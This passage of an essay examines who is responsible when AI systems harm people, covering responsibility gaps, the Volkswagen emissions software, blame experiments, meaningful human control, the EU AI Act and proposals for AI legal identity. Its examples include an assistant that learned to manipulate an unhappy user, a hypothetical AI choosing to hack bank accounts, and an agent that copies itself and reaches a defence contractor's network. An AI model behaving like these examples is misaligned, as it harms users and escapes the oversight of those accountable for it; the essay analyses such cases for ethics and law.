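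Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more highly than others, so in the moment they endorsed having judgements made for them. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that users had acted on the advice, for instance by sending a message Claude had written, and some users wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. But those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

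A person who sends a message in someone else's words can compare it with how she would have put things herself, and the reply gives her a reason to. If she acquires a false belief, she has nothing to compare it with until an event contradicts it. An assistant that has become part of a person's thinking may therefore be easiest to recognize as an outside influence when it acts for her, and hardest when it informs her. To learn which kind of influence the accountant was under, researchers would have to follow people like her for months, with their consent, and ask about their decisions before, during and after the conversations.

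## Who is responsible under each model

Suppose such a study found that the accountant would still be in her job if she had never opened the assistant, and that she rejected her wish to leave once she learned how it had formed. She might want an explanation or compensation, and would have to decide whom to ask. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The table shows who might meet those conditions in four versions of her story.

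| How she lost some autonomy | On the individual model | On the distributed model |
|---|---|---|
| The company told the assistant to steer unhappy workers to its recruitment site | The company, which used the assistant as a tool | The company, which had the most control over the process |
| The assistant learned in training that gloomy users come back | The assistant first, then the company that trained it | Everyone who could have changed the training or the business that rewarded it |
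| Her complaints and its sympathy reinforced each other | Perhaps nobody, since neither party set out to influence the other | Whoever could have interrupted the loop, which may include her |
| Her firm's software scored her as likely to leave, and her manager gave the best work to others | Perhaps nobody, if the scores were accurate and the manager acted sensibly | The vendor, the firm and its managers together |

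Under both models, the company is responsible in the first case. In the second, someone using the individual model may blame only the assistant, although blaming software achieves little unless somebody then corrects it. The last two cases are harder because everyone involved may have behaved reasonably.

### Gaps and many hands

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described one reason responsibility can be hard to assign. When an ordinary machine causes harm, people blame the operator if it worked as specified, as when a driver speeds, and the manufacturer if it did not, as when a car has bad brakes. Neither rule works for a machine that keeps learning, because the operator cannot predict what it will do and the manufacturer did not specify it. Matthias concluded that people must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harms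 for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

Prunkl's self-driving cars fit this description. If Beatrix's car taught itself to tailgate Adam and he crashed, neither she nor its engineers would have asked for that. But engineers who let a car learn by trial and error should expect it to learn some unwelcome behaviour, even if they cannot say what. Negligence law often requires only that people could have foreseen the general kind of harm, so the gap seems narrower than Matthias suggested. It remains where makers and users took every reasonable precaution, and it should shrink as more cases make learned misbehaviour easier to foresee.

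The problem of many hands is older and does not depend on learning machines. The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase in 1980 for government decisions to which so many officials contribute that nobody seems responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors contributed, as did the manufacturer's decision to leave out safety locks that earlier models had, and operators had grown used to error messages that seemed to mean little. Several people had made mistakes, but it was hard to attribute the deaths to any one of them.

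In 2013 Luciano Floridi extended the idea to cases in which nobody makes a mistake. He called this distributed morality, in which good or bad outcomes result from many interactions that are each morally neutral. Suppose the accountant's firm has 200 employees, and managers' reactions to the scores raise yearly departures from 10 to 20 per cent, or 20 extra departures. If 40 managers reacted, each accounts for half a departure on average, and no employee could show that her own manager had driven her out.

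Floridi proposed in 2016 that everyone in such a network should be fully responsible unless they can show that they had no part in the outcome. He borrowed this partly from strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defective product even if it was careful. This kind of responsibility is meant to give everyone a reason to correct the process, without blaming them. The vendor, for example, would want to find out how managers use its scores.

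The accountant is part of the network because she typed the messages that shaped the assistant's replies. A rule that makes every participant responsible by default would therefore make her responsible for the loss of her own autonomy. Floridi's default needs a further principle, most obviously that people should bear more responsibility the more they knew about the process and the more easily they could have changed it. The company could see how thousands of such conversations went, whereas she could see only her own.

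### The Volkswagen software

In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) treat agency as shared but responsibility as human. Their main example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen diesel cars sold in America contained software that could detect an emissions test. The software turned on the exhaust-cleaning equipment during a test and turned it off in ordinary driving, which raised emissions to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

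The software had what Johnson and Verdicchio call causal agency, because it made a difference to what happened. Only the people had intentional agency, the capacity to act on intentions. Neither kind alone explains the fraud, so Johnson and Verdicchio introduce triadic agency, which belongs to a user, a designer and an artifact acting together. They define the user as whoever commissions the artifact. Here the user was Volkswagen's top management, the designers were the engineers, and the artifact was the software.

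Top management claimed that the engineers had decided to cheat because they realized that the engines could not meet the standards without more investment, and did not want to bring their superiors bad news. An investigator who looked only for the person with the guilty intention might stop at the engineers. The triad directs attention back to the managers, who set the targets and created a corporate culture in which engineers feared the consequences of failure.

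Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI system, which invents the same trick unprompted. They argue that this system would still have only causal agency. Investigators would therefore turn to an earlier triad, in which managers commissioned the AI system and human engineers built it, and ask whether either group had neglected to keep it within the law. If machines had designed that system too, investigators could go back further and would eventually reach a human decision.

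This method is good for finding people to question, but the human decisions it finds may not be blameworthy. If the engineers had told the AI system to obey the law and had tested it thoroughly, the method would lead only to people who had done nothing wrong, and Matthias's gap would remain. In the original fraud, however, somebody had meant to deceive, and the involvement of many people did not prevent blame. In the United States, the company pleaded guilty in 2017, and judges sent an engineer and a manager to prison that year.

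The triad also leaves out the person who uses the finished product. This matters little in the Volkswagen case, because the drivers had no part in writing the software. But the accountant's messages helped produce every reply she received, so a description of her case that named only the company, its engineers and the assistant would be incomplete.

### Does either description let people off?

Critics say both models let those responsible escape blame. Timaite and Castelle suspect that talk of AI agency helps firms shift blame onto their products. The opposite worry about the distributed model is that if blame is shared among hundreds of people, programs and institutions, no one will feel responsible. Both criticisms are partly claims about how people react to a description, which researchers can test.

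In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI software for $432,500. The French collective behind it had used code that a young artist, Robbie Barrat, had shared online, and people disagreed about who deserved the credit. In a 2020 study of this kind of case, Ziv Epstein and colleagues described the AI system to some participants as a tool and to others as a human-like agent. Participants who read the second description assigned more responsibility to the AI system and to the technologist who had developed it, and less to the artist. These results concern credit for a picture, and people may assign blame for an injury differently.

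*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments that tested blame more directly. One had 50 participants and the other four had about 160 each, all from Britain or the United States. Each participant read a story in which hundreds of customers' accounts at a bank are hacked after a man, Henry Brown, talks to a widely used AI system. In the basic version, Brown asks the system to "generate money quickly" and it decides by itself to hack the accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. The table gives the average blame rating for each party in seven versions of the story.

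| Version of the story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not mentioned |
| The AI orders Brown to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | Not mentioned |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | Not mentioned |
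| Brown orders the hacking, and the developer had ignored a worrying safety test | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI consists of a language model and a separate tool that acts | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool | Not mentioned |

Brown's blame fell by 37 points when the AI system chose the crime. The first accusation is therefore partly right, because a machine that chooses its own means does shield its user from some blame. But participants did not treat the machine as a person. Brown received 94 points of blame for choosing the hacking, while the AI system received 74 for the same choice. Whether the AI system chose only the method or the goal as well made no difference to anyone's blame.

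Participants blamed a developer that had ignored its own test results almost as much as the criminal who gave the order. In another version, the AI system chose the crime after a developer had skipped adequate testing, and participants rated the AI system and the developer as similarly important causes. Mentioning the developer lowered the ratings for Brown but barely changed those for the AI system. If these reactions are typical, describing AI systems as agents protects their users from blame more than it protects the firms that make them, provided the public learns what the firms did. Participants in the first three experiments did not learn what the developer had done, so they could not blame it.

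Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible for what an autonomous system did. This conclusion is too strong. Matthias's claim was about whether anybody deserves blame, and people can blame someone who does not deserve it. The developers in these stories were also plainly at fault. A fairer study would measure whether participants still blamed a company that had run every test an expert could suggest.

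The last row of the table bears on the second accusation. Brown makes the same request as in the basic version and the accounts are hacked in the same way, but his blame drops from 50 to 28 when the story divides the machine into two parts. Total blame rose from about 124 points to 177, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount. They seem to have blamed him less because there were more machines to consider. The comparison is imperfect, since the two groups were in different experiments and had average ages of about 38 and 45. Still, it suggests that a long, accurate list of contributors may make the humans on it look less responsible.

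Courts can avoid this effect because, in many legal systems, a victim can recover the full loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who must then settle the shares among themselves. It is less clear how participants would judge either accusation in a case like the accountant's. Unlike the bank's customers, who did nothing, she wrote half of the conversation, and participants might well blame her for it.

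### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers and campaigners want to prevent responsibility gaps before any harm occurs. "Meaningful human control" spread as a phrase from about 2013 in debates on autonomous weapons, and in 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, its designers must make it possible to trace every outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for what it does.

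Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to approve each decision. The accountant's firm could apply both conditions to its retention software. The firm wants to keep good staff, so the software fails the tracking condition if it scores an employee who leaves at five to collect her child as though she had lost interest in the work. It fails the tracing condition if the vendor understands only the software and the managers understand only their teams, because then nobody knows that the scores are driving people away. The firm could fix this by assigning one person to find out how the scores affect departures and giving her the power to switch them off.

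Some philosophers of technology object that control runs only from person to machine, while influence runs both ways. A radar operator's judgement depends on what the screen displays. Over the years she may come to trust the software above her own senses, or lose the skill she would need to overrule it. A person put in charge for their ability to reason also brings tiredness, fear and bias. They argue that nobody can trace a decision that emerges from such an interaction to a particular person, and that faster or more accurate software will not change this. Boutin and Woodcock (2023) make a similar point about autonomous weapons, where many people and devices come between an operator and the result.

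One alternative is to define agency as impact, so that something is an agent in a given setting if it influences the activities of the people deciding what counts as an agent there. An ultrasound machine is an agent for a doctor who relies on its images but not for a colleague who disregards them. Agency also exists at several levels at once. A radar, its operator, the two together and the whole military unit can each be an agent, because each can have an impact. This definition avoids a practical difficulty for theorists who attribute agency only to the combination of people and things, which is that the law has to deal with individuals.

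The account also distinguishes six channels through which something can have an impact. Here they are for the retention software:

| Channel | Who or what has an impact through it |
|---|---|
| Goal setting | The manager who wants a stable team |
| Sensation | The software that records log-off times and course applications |
| Evaluation | The program that turns those records into a score |
| Action | The manager who gives the project to somebody else |
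| Design | The vendor |
| Regulation | Employment law and the firm's own rules |

If a manager accepts every score a program gives without question, the program has more impact on the choice than the manager, and therefore more agency, even though the manager formally makes the decision. This differs from the traditional view that whoever sets the goal matters most.

The best reply is that the tracing condition is a demand on designers, not a description of how decisions come about. A firm that cannot trace its software's effects to anyone who understood them has broken the condition and should not have used the software. Johnson and Verdicchio support this reply by arguing that people always made some earlier choice to build a machine and give it a task. The impact account is compatible with this, because people can exercise a great deal of agency through design and regulation. Impact is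 also a poor measure of responsibility. On this account, a die becomes an agent when somebody rolls it to decide what to wear, but nobody would hold the die responsible for the choice.

The objection still applies to a common way of meeting the condition, which is to appoint a supervisor and trace everything to her. If she sees 300 scores a day and no one has ever shown her what happens to the employees, she lacks the knowledge and control that blame requires. The managers who gave her that job are better candidates for blame.

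### Where the EU AI Act draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. Among other practices, Article 5 bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting people's vulnerability because of age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

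The ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, as well as those with that objective, so a company cannot defend itself merely by showing that it meant no harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it. In the accountant's second case, the assistant learned that gloomy users come back. It is doubtful whether anyone manipulated her under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires intention, but the company might still be liable under Article 5.

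Her third case, in which her complaints and the assistant's sympathy reinforced each other, is much less likely to fall under the ban, because the assistant may have given only agreeable replies and used no manipulative technique. Under the Act's preamble, it also may not be possible to presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the provider or deployer could not control. A regulator would have to decide whether her unhappiness at work was such a factor or an ordinary feature of the people who use chat assistants. The legislators' boundary between the system and the person it affects suits the individual model, but they also had to address cases where the cause lies on both sides.

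Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The high-risk list includes software that allocates work on the basis of personal behaviour and software that decides who gets into a course. The firm's retention scores would therefore probably count as high-risk if managers used them to assign projects. A program that screened the accountant's teacher-training application probably would too, but the chat assistant normally would not.

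Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, *The National Law Review* reported that month. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Even then, an overseer could comply with Article 14 and miss the harm. She might find the retention scores accurate without realizing that managers' reactions to them had helped make them accurate, because the article requires her to monitor the software's output, not what managers do after reading it. The firm would need to treat the software and the managers who use it as one system.

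### Counting AI systems and giving them duties

These rules also assume that an investigator can find out which system acted and who was behind it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect this to become much harder. They imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, the other systems say they followed instructions, and nobody can identify which system approved the connection to the contractor.

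The law would need two kinds of identification in such a case. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to a human or company, so that a court can ask whether they were careless. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals. This is hard because several units could qualify, as with instances and personas.

Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity is not enough, because the people who deploy AI agents cannot watch everything those agents do. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be absurd for the law to punish only Walmart. They therefore want the law to be able to penalize AI agents directly, which requires knowing where one agent ends and another begins. In their example, nobody can tell the twins Anna and Betty apart, and Anna is always punished for what Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will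 not deter her. If the twins care only that at least one of them prospers, Anna might confess to Betty's crimes, and the law would have to punish both. Whether to penalize one agent or a group therefore depends on whose goals the penalty would frustrate.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, which would lead investigators to the registered owners. That deals with thin identity. For thick identity, the proposal relies on self-interest. An AI manager needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it should give the certificate only to systems that share those goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and disappear, and those that survived would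 behave like single agents with assets to lose.

Arbel and colleagues start from the same premise as Johnson and Verdicchio, that responsibility exists to influence behaviour, but reach the opposite conclusion. Johnson and Verdicchio thought only people can feel the pressure, while Arbel and colleagues reply that anything that pursues goals and adapts to negative consequences can respond to a penalty, whether or not it has a mind. The causal test helps to decide who is right about a particular system. A penalty for showing extreme items could change the behaviour of the video service's planner, provided it had information about the rule and the penalty counted against its objective. Fining the ranker would be pointless, so the law would have to act on the company that retrains it.

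The A-corp is also better suited to harms that come from a single act, such as a payment, a contract or a college application, because a certificate can mark that act. If a software agent wrote to the accountant's old university without her knowledge, the certificate would be useful evidence. It would help her less with six weeks of sympathetic replies, because no single reply would need certifying and she already knows which company sold her the assistant.

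*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for practical reasons, and suggests that they can be conferred separately. A society could make an AI system liable to penalties without giving it a vote, or allow it to make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's precedents include ships, which courts can arrest and sell to pay for damage when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand recognized the Whanganui River as an ancestor of the local Māori people and gave it legal personhood in 2017, which served mainly to protect it.

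The ship is the model for AI systems with no identifiable owner. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own server could go on running for years after its owner died. If it then caused harm, a court could seize its funds or shut it down. For agents with an owner, Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing from Roman law, under which a slave could trade with a separate fund, the *peculium*, that capped the master's liability. An AI agent might have to hold registered capital or insurance in the same way. But a cap protects the owner. A company that gave a risky agent a small fund would keep the profits, while victims could recover only what the fund contained. Bryson and her co-authors feared something close to this when they opposed legal personhood for AI systems.

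Leibo and colleagues describe two ways of holding AI agents accountable, which roughly match the individual and distributed models. In an individualist system, each agent has a permanent identity. If a court finds an agent guilty, it revokes that agent's registration, but similar agents keep operating. In a relational system, an agent exists legally only through its roles, for example as one program's subordinate and another's partner. If it causes harm, it receives the heaviest penalty, but its supervisors face closer monitoring, and so may its partners and later agents from the same line.

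The relational version would make it harder for an agent to escape punishment by copying itself under a new name, because the copy would need new supervisors willing to vouch for it. It could also penalize agents, and through them their owners, for failures they could not have noticed. Floridi's default does the same, and both need to be corrected for how much each party could see and change.

Both versions leave the makers of the underlying language models to other rules. Leibo and colleagues assume that these few, identifiable companies already meet their obligations, and focus on the agents that other people build from their models. In the accountant's case, the company that trained the model also ran the assistant, and its training determined which replies she was likely to receive. A certificate or registered title for the assistant would not show what the company had trained the model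 to favour, so she would still have to get that information from the company.
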